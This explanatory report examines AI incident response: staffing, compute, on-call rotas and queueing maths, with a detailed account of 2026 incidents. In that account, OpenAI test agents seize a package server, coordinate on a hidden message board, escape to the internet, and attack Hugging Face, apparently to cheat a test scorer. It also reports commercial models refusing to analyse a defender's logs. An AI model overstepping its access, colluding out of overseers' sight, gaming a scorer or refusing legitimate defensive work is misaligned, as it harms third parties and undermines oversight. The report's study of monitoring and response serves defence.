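# How staffing and compute budgets affect an AI developer's capacity to respond to incidents

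## What does responding to an AI incident require?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models and sell access to them. Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by running programs, opening files and sending requests to other computers. When an AI system does something harmful, or something its developer had ruled out, people at the company have to notice the signs, work out what they mean, stop the activity, tell whoever it affected and fix the cause. This work, called incident response, takes staff time and computing power ("compute") that the company could otherwise spend on its next model.

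An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm, or crosses a set boundary in a way that could cause harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses a narrower definition, in which only actual harm makes an incident and potential danger is a "hazard". The harms it lists, as reproduced by beSpacific, are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Under that definition, an agent that gets into a forbidden server and touches nothing is only a hazard. The distinction may be useful to a regulator counting harms, but it is not much help to a responder (the person who has to assess an alert and act on it), who cannot know at first whether the agent touched anything and has the same work to do either way.

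Developers learn about incidents in different ways. In misuse, a person uses a working model to cause harm, such as by writing phishing emails. The evidence is in customer accounts, which the developer can close. A product failure affects people who use the model in good faith, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the developer often learns of it from complaints. Unauthorised action by an AI agent during training, testing or internal use is harder to detect. The developer is then both operator and user, so there is no customer to complain, and if the company's own monitoring misses the event, the victim may be the first to notice. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents was an incident of this third kind.

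### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a developer is training a coding agent over a weekend. At 02:10 on Saturday, the agent finds a password left in a configuration file and uses it to log in to a server holding another team's data. The agent should not be able to reach that server.

Published frameworks divide the response to an AI incident into different numbers of stages. The US standards agency NIST has three (detect, respond, recover), supported by preparation and with lessons feeding back into the process. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines with four stages, from prevention to reconstruction. Nine stages suit a discussion of budgets better because each requires different people or a different kind of permission.

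Before an incident, somebody has to list which agents are running and what access they have, turn on logging, write down who may stop what, and put people on call, meaning reachable outside working hours and bound to respond within a set time. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends a team of machine-learning engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, business managers and communications staff. Compute at this stage is mostly storage. Investigators need the raw outputs from the incident, and no later spending can replace outputs that weren't saved, because a model will generally not give exactly the same output twice, even from the same input. Microsoft notes on its security blog that AI systems often log little and keep it briefly to protect users' privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises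 companies to settle this trade-off before an incident.

At 02:50 a monitor raises an alert. This kind of detection uses mainly compute. The monitor may be a simple network rule, or a language model that reads what agents do and flags what looks wrong. The share of activity it examines is called its monitoring coverage. If the developer had saved money by examining only a random tenth of its agent sessions, there would have been a 90% chance that nothing flagged this one.

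The on-call responder opens the alert at 03:05 and begins the assessment. The run's designers may have granted that access without telling anyone, in which case the alert is a false positive. To find out, she needs the transcript (the running record of what the agent wrote and did), a tool for searching it, and some compute so that a model can summarise it. Most of all, she needs somebody who knows what the run was supposed to do, and that person is probably asleep. Without their help, she may dismiss a real incident or shut down far too much. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". She reaches the right researcher by phone, and by 03:35 she is sure whether the alert is real.

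Once responders are sure there is an incident, stopping it takes one or two people, next to no compute, and permission. In CoSAI's sample table of duties, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list clearly defined authority to take disruptive action among the conditions for effective response. Some of them work for firms that sell AI security services, though this matters more for their other recommendations. Halting a large training run leaves expensive chips idle and can lose hours of progress, so a responder without written authority will first look for a manager's approval to avoid taking the blame alone. Microsoft describes the consequences of a needless escalation as minor and those of a late one as potentially severe. That is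 surely right about alerting someone, but needlessly halting a large run is expensive, which is a good reason to build ways of stopping one agent without stopping the rest.

The commander agrees at 03:50, and containment begins. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways to attack AI agents, recommends revoking a suspect agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues and taking a snapshot of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. An infrastructure engineer with administrator rights can do this in minutes if the tools exist, and in the example the last connection closes at 04:05. The guides differ on the order of work. CoSAI asks for forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft puts stopping the harm first and investigates in parallel. Microsoft's order looks safer for an agent that is still active, and freezing the sandbox instead of deleting it gets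 most of the benefit of both. If nobody has built a way to shut off a single agent, the engineer must either shut everything down or wait. *AIR* (2026) describes a more automatic approach that builds checks, containment and recovery into the loop in which the agent acts. This might work in seconds, but only on events that the checks recognise.

Investigation will probably take longer than everything before it and involve more people. Security staff trace the logins and look for copies of the password. Researchers re-run the model from saved versions to see how often it repeats the behaviour, which takes chips away from other work. Language models can help with the reading, as they did for Hugging Face after the July break-in, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), but they cannot yet replace investigators. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten simulated cloud systems that an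 attacker had already compromised, and scored them against 280 checkpoints designed by security experts. The models reliably found the problems that an alert had pointed to, but they struggled to investigate beyond the alert and to finish the repair. Those were conventional intrusions, and other language models did the grading, so the result may not carry over to a misbehaving agent's transcripts. The weakness would matter there, because an investigator who stopped at the alert would find the password in the configuration file but miss the reason the agent used it.

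Meanwhile the owners of the server need to be told, and perhaps customers and public authorities do too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to an authority, from response, and points out that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. Lawyers and communications staff can draft the notice, but the facts have to come from the same few investigators, under legal deadlines that Zhang and colleagues say can be as short as 24 hours. The Forum argues that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume the analysis is finished. Its members are the large developers who would have to file those reports, so it has an interest in making this argument, but a thinly staffed team really would struggle to investigate and report at the same time. Failing to notify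 owners also does harm, because they will go on trusting a server that an intruder has entered.

Restoration happens in steps. In Microsoft's version, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access within the first hour, widen these measures over the next 24 hours, and fix the source later. They monitor the system after each step, because one passing test proves little about a system that answers differently each time. For the weekend agent, that could mean changing a password and closing a network route by morning, checking all other runs on Sunday, and changing the training over the following weeks so that the model stops searching for passwords. Changing the training requires specialists and a lot of compute for retraining and testing, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to put it off.

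The last step is to learn from the incident. The developer holds a review that gives every repair an owner and a deadline, as CoSAI recommends, then adds a test that replays the incident against future models and runs exercises so that staff can contain the next incident faster. This takes little beyond staff time, but it is easy to skip because skipping it causes no immediate visible failure.

### Measuring the intervals

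Two intervals matter most. Time to detect runs from when the harmful or unauthorised activity starts until the developer recognises it as an incident. Time to contain runs from that recognition until the activity ends. Below is the hypothetical night again, with the resource that mostly determines the length of each wait.

| Clock | Event | Minutes since the previous event | What mostly sets the wait |
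|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Agent logs in to the server | – | – |
| 02:50 | Monitor raises an alert | 40 | Monitoring compute and coverage |
| 03:05 | Responder opens the alert | 15 | People on call; alerts already waiting |
| 03:35 | Responder recognises an incident | 30 | Transcript tools; someone who knows the run |
| 03:50 | Commander decides to stop the agent | 15 | Authority |
| 04:05 | Last connection closes | 15 | Containment tools and administrator rights |

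Time to detect is 85 minutes and time to contain is 30. A company that stopped the detection clock at the alert would report 40 minutes for the same incident, so figures from different companies may not be comparable. The table also shows that any single purchase can remove only part of the delay. Even an instant monitor would save only 40 of the 115 minutes, and more responders would not shorten the 15 minutes spent getting permission.

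### How AI incidents differ from ordinary security incidents

Companies have handled computer break-ins for decades, and much of that experience applies to AI incidents. Microsoft says that the fundamentals still hold, and the Frontier Model Forum advises building on existing staff and procedures. That experience is less useful for assessment and investigation. In an ordinary software incident, responders trace a known path through the code, find the defect, patch it and rerun the same input to confirm that the patch works. In an AI incident, the cause may be the model's own behaviour, which depends on its training data, later adjustments, the user's request and any documents it has read, so investigators may never narrow it down to one defect. The weekend example had no intruder in the usual sense, because the developer started the process itself and the password was genuine.

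Gekker and colleagues argue that existing response frameworks largely don't cover misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend, and that there are no clear ways to detect these incidents, trace their causes or repair them. CoSAI's guide supports this, since it has an entry for "Rogue Agentic AI" but uses the example of an agent that closes a curtain when somebody says thanks.

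There is also a lot of evidence to read. If 1,000 agents each leave 50,000 words of transcript, someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 3,300 hours to read it all, so most of it will go unread unless software reads it. The work left for people requires several specialisms at once. Security staff can trace a stolen credential from machine to machine. Alignment researchers, who study whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions, can judge whether the agent misread an instruction or has picked up a general habit of going around obstacles. The training staff know what changed in last week's run and how to undo it. A developer with plenty of security analysts can still be stuck at 03:05 if the other two groups have no on-call rota.

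### Capacity and demand

The Frontier Model Forum advises institutions to match their response capacity to the volume and severity of the incidents they expect. For AI agents, speed matters too. Two responders who each spend 20 minutes per alert can clear six alerts an hour. They can keep up with four an hour, but at eight, the backlog grows by two every hour and reaches 16 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Capacity planned around average alerts can also fall short, because one severe incident can occupy the whole team for days while ordinary alerts keep arriving. An agent that acts once every five seconds performs 1,380 actions in the 115 minutes of the example, while a human intruder at a keyboard might manage a small fraction of that. A developer that doubles the number of agents it runs without increasing its response budget reduces its capacity relative to demand.

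Standing capacity is the people, compute and tools that a developer keeps available for response before anything happens. Every response step in the example up to 04:05 relied on it. Surge capacity is what the developer can move over from other work, such as researchers from other teams or chips from a training run, or hire from outside, such as the lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors that the Forum mentions. Surge capacity costs less because those people do other work the rest of the year, and it may be the only affordable way to get enough people for a long investigation. But it takes time to start, because helpers need access rights and a briefing, contractors need a contract, and borrowed chips are no use without monitoring or analysis software ready to run on them.

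### High-reliability organisations

Other organisations have dealt with rare, fast and damaging failures for much longer than AI developers have. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and a nuclear power plant, all of which had far fewer serious accidents than their complexity would suggest. The term "high-reliability organisation" comes from that work. *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, later summarised the findings as five features. High-reliability organisations are preoccupied with failure, so they treat a small fault as a warning. They are reluctant to simplify, and distrust the first convenient explanation. They are sensitive to operations, which means that leaders know what is happening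 on the front line now. They are committed to resilience, and practise recovering from errors as well as preventing them. They defer to expertise, so in an emergency whoever knows most can make the decision, whatever their rank. The researchers chose these organisations because their records were already good, so the findings describe reliable organisations but do not prove what made them reliable.

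### First-, second- and third-order effects of a cut

Cutting response capacity can cause damage in stages. The first-order effect is the immediate result, second-order effects follow from that result, and third-order effects follow from the second-order ones. If the developer in the example halves its night rota to save money, the first-order effect is that alerts wait longer at night. To keep up, the remaining responders raise the threshold at which the monitor alerts them, and the second-order effect is that fewer alerts arrive. A year later, managers see the number of recorded incidents falling, conclude that the risk has gone down, and cut the day rota as well, which is a third-order effect.

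## How quickly did AI developers detect and stop the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about nine days to realise that its own agents had done it. By then the break-in had been over for a week. When another OpenAI agent got onto the internet in September, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person reviewed the flag three minutes later.

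Most of the evidence on the timing of OpenAI's response in July comes from a technical report the company published in August 2026. The report gives many times to the minute (all times below are in UTC). OpenAI was describing its own failure, but it hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their agreed scope excluded how OpenAI's staff handled the incident, so they cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its response.

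### Warnings from May to early July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It relied on closed environments to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but the agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had started leaving notes for one another on that server, and on 26 May they used it to reach the internet.

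Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. On the same day, agents doing unrelated work used leaked login tokens to create files on Hugging Face, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the two.

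At 20:15 on 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found its agents using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

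That advice had some merit, because agents in a test of hacking skills are supposed to probe things, and a responder who stopped every run that set off a security tool would ruin many legitimate tests. But the responders had also found agents talking to each other and moving through a shared server, which was not part of the test. It is also unclear who made the decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff "determined" that the run could continue. OpenAI instead uses the word "advised", which leaves open whether someone else had the authority to decide, and whether that person ever heard about the alert.

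The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Staff investigating the outage found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other changes to the server, and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. According to OpenAI's website, the security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server. The rebuilt server was online at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident was opened. OpenAI reported the flaw the same day to JFrog, which makes the server's software.

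OpenAI took almost exactly nine days to detect the incident after the agents gained administrator rights, and less than five and a half hours to contain it. The first alert came within little more than a day. Nearly all the delay came after responders had that alert, so a faster monitor would have saved very little time.

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The repair had closed the routes responders knew about, but OpenAI was still running persistent agents on tasks that some of them could not solve honestly. These agents looked for other routes. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at this point, or did not understand what the communication between agents meant. But one team had seen the board in late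 May, and the 27 June responders had seen it too.

### The break-in and Hugging Face's response

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the new round of tests. METR counts roughly 1,200 that joined a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They were looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face thinks they wanted to steal the answers.

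The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's internal systems came at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. By that afternoon the agents were running commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face recorded their last action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak.

These times are less exact than they look. Hugging Face published its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to 02:28 on 9 July, because Hugging Face includes the agents' activity on other companies' systems before they reached its own. Hugging Face and OpenAI also disagree about part of that activity. The agents used a program on an outside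 cloud service as a base, and Hugging Face reports that they were running commands there with full privileges more than seven hours before OpenAI's first confirmed record of them doing so.

Hugging Face does not say when it recognised the attack, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 58 hours went to detection and how much to containment. It must have recognised the attack before 14:14 on the Monday, because the last action came after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT firm. The cut-off may not fully explain why the attack ended, since METR found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July and does not know why.

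Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, reports that AI-assisted detection exposed the intrusion through connections between several signals, after language models sorted through the company's security data. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was happening, and Hugging Face had not connected them or raised their severity as it should have. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face connected the signals late. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that no responder was paged that quickly on the weekend of the attack.

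The investigation was also delayed because the commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Their safety filters could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says this did in hours what would usually take days, and advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand. It does not say how long the refusals delayed the investigation. The computing power affected the quality of the response as well as its speed. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets that Hugging Face eventually found in them, so a team that relied on that search alone would not have known to replace the rest.

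METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used free model access worth roughly $400,000. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too many for three people to read, and METR says it had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

### How OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had leaked.

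At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems had triggered the alert, and OpenAI says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's monitoring never caught the break-in itself. The company found it while investigating the alert, and might have taken much longer if the agents had not attacked its own systems too.

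The alert arrived at 05:03 in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 10:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a store of credentials, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. They also took control of the machine the package server ran on and created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not say where its responders were or when one of them first opened the alert, so the delay could have come from an unread alert, a difficult assessment, slow tools or some combination of these.

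Responders made the connection on 20 July, almost by accident. They had found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The gap between the end of the attack and this discovery matches a Reuters report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, that the attacker went unidentified for about a week.

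Hugging Face contained the break-in with its own staff and at its own expense. The activity had stopped before OpenAI recognised it, so a time to contain is not very meaningful for OpenAI. OpenAI still had to shut down the models involved. On 20 July it blocked new ExploitGym runs. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was off, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

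### September and the other incidents

The September case began on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run. The flag took at most 15 minutes, whereas in July agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert of 19 July. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because one agent contacting a chatbot is easier to spot than hundreds of agents working through other companies' systems. Still, someone was available to look at the flag within three minutes, even on a Sunday. How long OpenAI then took to stop the agent is unclear, so the case is good evidence of faster detection but weaker evidence of faster containment.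 OpenAI afterwards paused much of its other training.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, claimed in *The Atlantic* that a "kill switch" also failed to stop a rogue agent in a recent incident. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* repeats the claim but doesn't give a date or explain what the switch was supposed to do. OpenAI's August report describes no matching event. The claim is plausible, because the company was then still building tools to halt evaluations across the whole organisation and had missed one running model in July. The incident could be the September escape or another event, and there is too little detail to establish when the switch failed or why.

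Outside contractors can also discover incidents before the developer does. On 29 July, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI about a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's models were supposed to have no internet access. A set-up mistake had connected them, and the target's made-up name happened to match that of a real website. According to OpenAI, one model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. In such cases, the developer depends on the contractor's monitoring, however many responders it employs.

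Anthropic disclosed something similar on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest of these tests. Anthropic may have recognised the problem well before it announced it, so this gap doesn't show how long detection took.

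The table puts the incidents side by side. "Unknown" means that the accounts named in this section give no time.

| Incident | Start | First sign | Recognition | Containment | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June, security alert | 5 July, 19:50 (9 days after start) | By 01:16 on 6 July (under 5.5 hours after recognition) | 6 July, to the software's maker |
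| Hugging Face break-in, handled by OpenAI | 11 July, 04:38 | 16 July, Hugging Face's announcement | 20 July (about 9 days) | Already over | 20 July, to Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face break-in, handled by Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Unknown | Before 14:14 on 13 July (under 58 hours) | By 14:14 on 13 July | 16 July, public announcement |
| Attack on OpenAI's research systems | 9 July | 19 July, 12:03, security alert | 19 July, hour unknown (about 10 days) | Began at 17:37 on 19 July | OpenAI's own systems |
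| September network escape | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Human review 3 minutes after the flag | Unknown | Unknown |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI learned of it on 29 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public disclosure 30 July |

### What caused the delays

None of these sources attributes any of the delays to headcount or budget, but both may still have contributed. Companies have little reason to disclose that they were short of staff, and OpenAI does not publish how many people were on call or how many other alerts they were handling. A bad decision by an overworked responder can also look like a simple misjudgement in a report. Still, the July timeline gives some idea of which delays more people could have shortened.

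The delay after the late-May sighting seems to have come from unclear responsibility. Six weeks later, the people in charge of incident response still did not know about it. It is not clear that more staff would have helped, since the team that saw the problem needed somewhere to report it. OpenAI seems to agree, because its planned fixes include set triggers for escalating a signal to someone who can act on it, a list of teams that must take part in a response, and clearer rules on who may pause or end an activity. It explains that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident.

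On 27 June the monitoring worked and people were available, so the main cause was misjudgement, probably made worse by uncertainty about who could stop the run. The responders also seem to have missed the agents' administrator rights, which their colleagues found on 5 July. The models in *SecRespond* had the same trouble looking beyond an alert. A second responder with time to keep investigating might have found the unauthorised account that weekend. There is no direct evidence of understaffing, though it is more plausible here than at any other point in the timeline.

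Restarting the tests on 7 July was a different kind of misjudgement. OpenAI treated the takeover as a flaw in the server's software, fixed the flaw and carried on. That would be sensible after an ordinary security incident, but the agents were still there, and nobody had changed whatever made them look for a way out. An alignment researcher might have objected, but OpenAI does not say whether one was involved in the decision or why it resumed the tests so quickly.

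A lack of monitoring explains most of the delay from 8 to 19 July. OpenAI already had language models reading the reasoning of some of its agents, but it had concentrated on the agents its staff used for coding and paid less attention to research workloads. Of the July delays, this one is most clearly connected with resources, because wider monitoring uses more compute. OpenAI does not say that it left the gap to save money, and it may have thought its closed environments were good enough. The security team did receive an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the team more than a day before the break-in, but this would have helped only if responders had acted differently. That is presumably why OpenAI also now expects them to pause an activity if they cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes.

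OpenAI's response between Hugging Face's announcement and 20 July is harder to explain. Hugging Face had described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a tool for security research, and OpenAI had just dealt with autonomous agents that broke out of their restrictions during a security test. Anyone who knew both facts had good reason to ask whether they were connected, but OpenAI asked only about its own data. The people who spoke to Hugging Face may never have heard about the package server, which would be another case of unclear ownership, or they may have known about it and thought a connection too far-fetched.

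Absent staff, missing tools, or both could explain the five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI's plan to build a quick way to halt evaluations by type suggests that its responders did not have one. Hugging Face's new rule about paging people on any day of the week suggests a gap in its weekend cover, or at least in how alerts reached the people on call.

The alert of 27 June, the outage of 4 July (also a US public holiday), the break-in, the alert of 19 July and the September escape all fell or began on a weekend. With so few events, this may be chance. But agents keep working when offices are empty, and each time the first response depended on whoever was covering the weekend.

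### Were the warnings clear at the time?

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. This wording implies that only someone who already knew about the break-in could have recognised the signals, which is partly true. Investigators who know about the break-in can search months of records for its origins, while the responders in June had one alert about a test in which agents were supposed to behave like hackers. OpenAI also calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so its staff had no earlier example to learn from.

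According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson argues in his essay that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, which practically guarantees failures. He contrasts this with nuclear engineering and aviation, where experts build in enough redundancy that a single mistake should not cause a disaster. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the June alert looked alarming, because a well-designed organisation would not have let so much depend on one on-call decision. Robinson is a former insider with a public disagreement, however, and his argument concerns OpenAI's culture more than this particular alert. On his blog, Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the US law against computer intrusion. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got out of control.

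The defence that the danger was clear only in hindsight is reasonable for late May, when one team saw some odd behaviour and nobody outside the company had reported any harm. It is less convincing for 27 June, when responders had correctly worked out that agents were using a shared server to communicate and move through the network. It is very weak for 5 July, when OpenAI knew that somebody or something inside its tests had taken over one of its servers. That was reason enough to keep the tests switched off until it understood why, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

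## How does the number of responders change response time?

Several of the 2026 incidents first showed signs at a weekend, when most staff were off. Covering those hours is expensive. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job fills about 40 of them, so keeping one responder awake and at work around the clock takes 4.2 people. If each of them spends eight weeks a year on leave, off sick or in training, the number rises to five. A developer that wants four responders on duty at all times needs to employ about 20.

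On-call cover needs fewer people, because a responder can sleep or do other work until an alert comes. Google's *Being On-Call* recommends that its site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, spend at least half their time on engineering projects and at most a quarter on call, which leaves up to a quarter for other operational work. Google assumes two people on call at once, a primary and a secondary, in week-long shifts. A single site therefore needs at least eight engineers, so that each is on call no more than one week in four. For a team split between two sites, O'Reilly's *Being On-Call*, the publisher's copy of the same chapter, gives a minimum of six engineers at each, partly to respect the same limit and partly so that each site has enough engineers to function as a team.

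Google's *On-Call* also sets a target of at most two incidents per shift and adds that reliability should never come at the expense of an engineer's health. Engineers need the time reserved for projects to fix the problems that keep paging them. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, a Google engineer, describes a "fatigue limit" on incidents but warns that Google's habits may not suit everyone. The numbers come only from Google's experience, and Google can afford large teams.

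In practice, many teams took seven engineers per site as the minimum, according to an article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals. A team large enough for an on-call rota may be too large for the service it looks after, according to the same article, so it often takes on several services. These are sometimes very different, and the team's members struggle to know them all. AI developers are likely to face the same problem. If security staff, alignment researchers and training staff each had a rota on Google's single-site pattern, the developer would need 24 people, and the researcher who answered a call might still know nothing about the training run involved.

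### How long alerts wait

Google's rota is meant for a service that pages somebody twice a shift. A monitor that raises an alert every ten minutes needs people working at their desks throughout the shift, and how many it needs depends on how alerts queue. Call centres commonly solve the same problem with the Erlang C formula, which Agner Krarup Erlang derived for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century.

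The formula has three inputs: the number of alerts that arrive per hour (λ), the number one responder can clear per hour (μ), and the number of responders (c). Dividing λ by μ gives the load, a, which is the average number of responders the alerts keep busy. Dividing the load by c gives the utilisation, ρ, the share of their time that responders spend on alerts. TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models*, a set of notes on queueing theory, gives the probability C that a new alert finds everyone busy:

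$$C = \frac{a^c}{a^c + c!\,(1-\rho)\left(1 + a + \dfrac{a^2}{2!} + \dots + \dfrac{a^{c-1}}{(c-1)!}\right)}$$

The team's spare capacity is cμ − λ, the number of extra alerts it could clear each hour. The mean wait, including alerts that don't wait, is C/(cμ − λ) hours. The probability that an alert waits longer than t hours is C·e^(−(cμ − λ)t).

A hypothetical developer's monitors raise six alerts an hour, and each alert takes an average of 20 minutes to assess. One responder can assess three an hour, so the load is two. With four responders, C is 0.174 and the spare capacity is six alerts an hour, so the mean wait is 0.174/6 hours, or 1.7 minutes. The table shows the results for other numbers of responders and alerts.

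| Alerts per hour | Responders | Utilisation | Mean wait | Alerts waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |
| 6 | 3 | 67% | 8.9 minutes | 9.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 1.7 minutes | 0.9% |
| 6 | 5 | 40% | 0.4 minutes | Under 0.1% |
| 8 | 3 | 89% | 48 minutes | 48% |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 5.7 minutes | 5.1% |

Two responders who can clear exactly six alerts an hour still fall behind because alerts arrive irregularly. In quiet spells they have nothing to do, and they can't use that time to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet.

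Cutting the team from four responders to three saves a quarter of the wages but makes the average alert wait five times as long. Waits of more than half an hour become eleven times as common. *Call Center Mathematics* (Koole, 2010) gives a similar example with a load of five, where callers wait an average of 48 seconds with seven agents and 17 seconds with eight.

The cut becomes more dangerous when the developer starts running more agents. Three responders handling six alerts an hour are idle a third of the time, which may look wasteful in a budget review. But if the number of alerts rises by a third, the mean wait grows from 8.9 minutes to 48. With four responders, the same increase adds only four minutes.

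### Where the model is too simple

Erlang's formula assumes that alerts arrive independently. Copies of one model working in one environment will often find the same hole, so their alerts tend to cluster. Suppose 12 alerts, two hours' worth in the example, arrive at once, and each takes exactly 20 minutes. With four responders, the last four alerts would wait 40 minutes, and the average wait would be 20 minutes instead of 1.7. A responder who spots the common cause might clear the whole cluster together, which would shorten these waits.

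The model also assumes that teams handle alerts in order of arrival, but real teams take severe ones first, which greatly shortens the wait for those alerts. If one of the eight alerts an hour in the table's worst case is severe and goes to the front of the queue, it waits six minutes on average and the others wait 54. This benefit depends on the monitor labelling alerts correctly, which it doesn't always do. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, says that after the September escape OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitors had not always given these the expected severity. In some alerts, an agent's failure to get the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it had never got out.

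A shortage of the right skills can do more harm than a shortage of people. In the model, any responder can take any alert. If the three responders in the example are instead a security analyst, an alignment researcher and a training engineer, who each get a third of the alerts and cannot do one another's work, the mean wait rises from 8.9 minutes to 40 with the same payroll. Training people to make a first assessment outside their own field may therefore be cheaper than hiring a fourth responder.

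The delay includes both the wait in the queue and the assessment itself. An agent that acts every five seconds takes about 20 actions during a 1.7-minute wait and another 240 during a 20-minute assessment. A fifth responder would prevent about 16 of those 260 actions. Past a certain number of staff, a developer gains more from better tools for assessing alerts, or from pausing the agent before the assessment begins, than from adding responders.

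### False positives and alert fatigue

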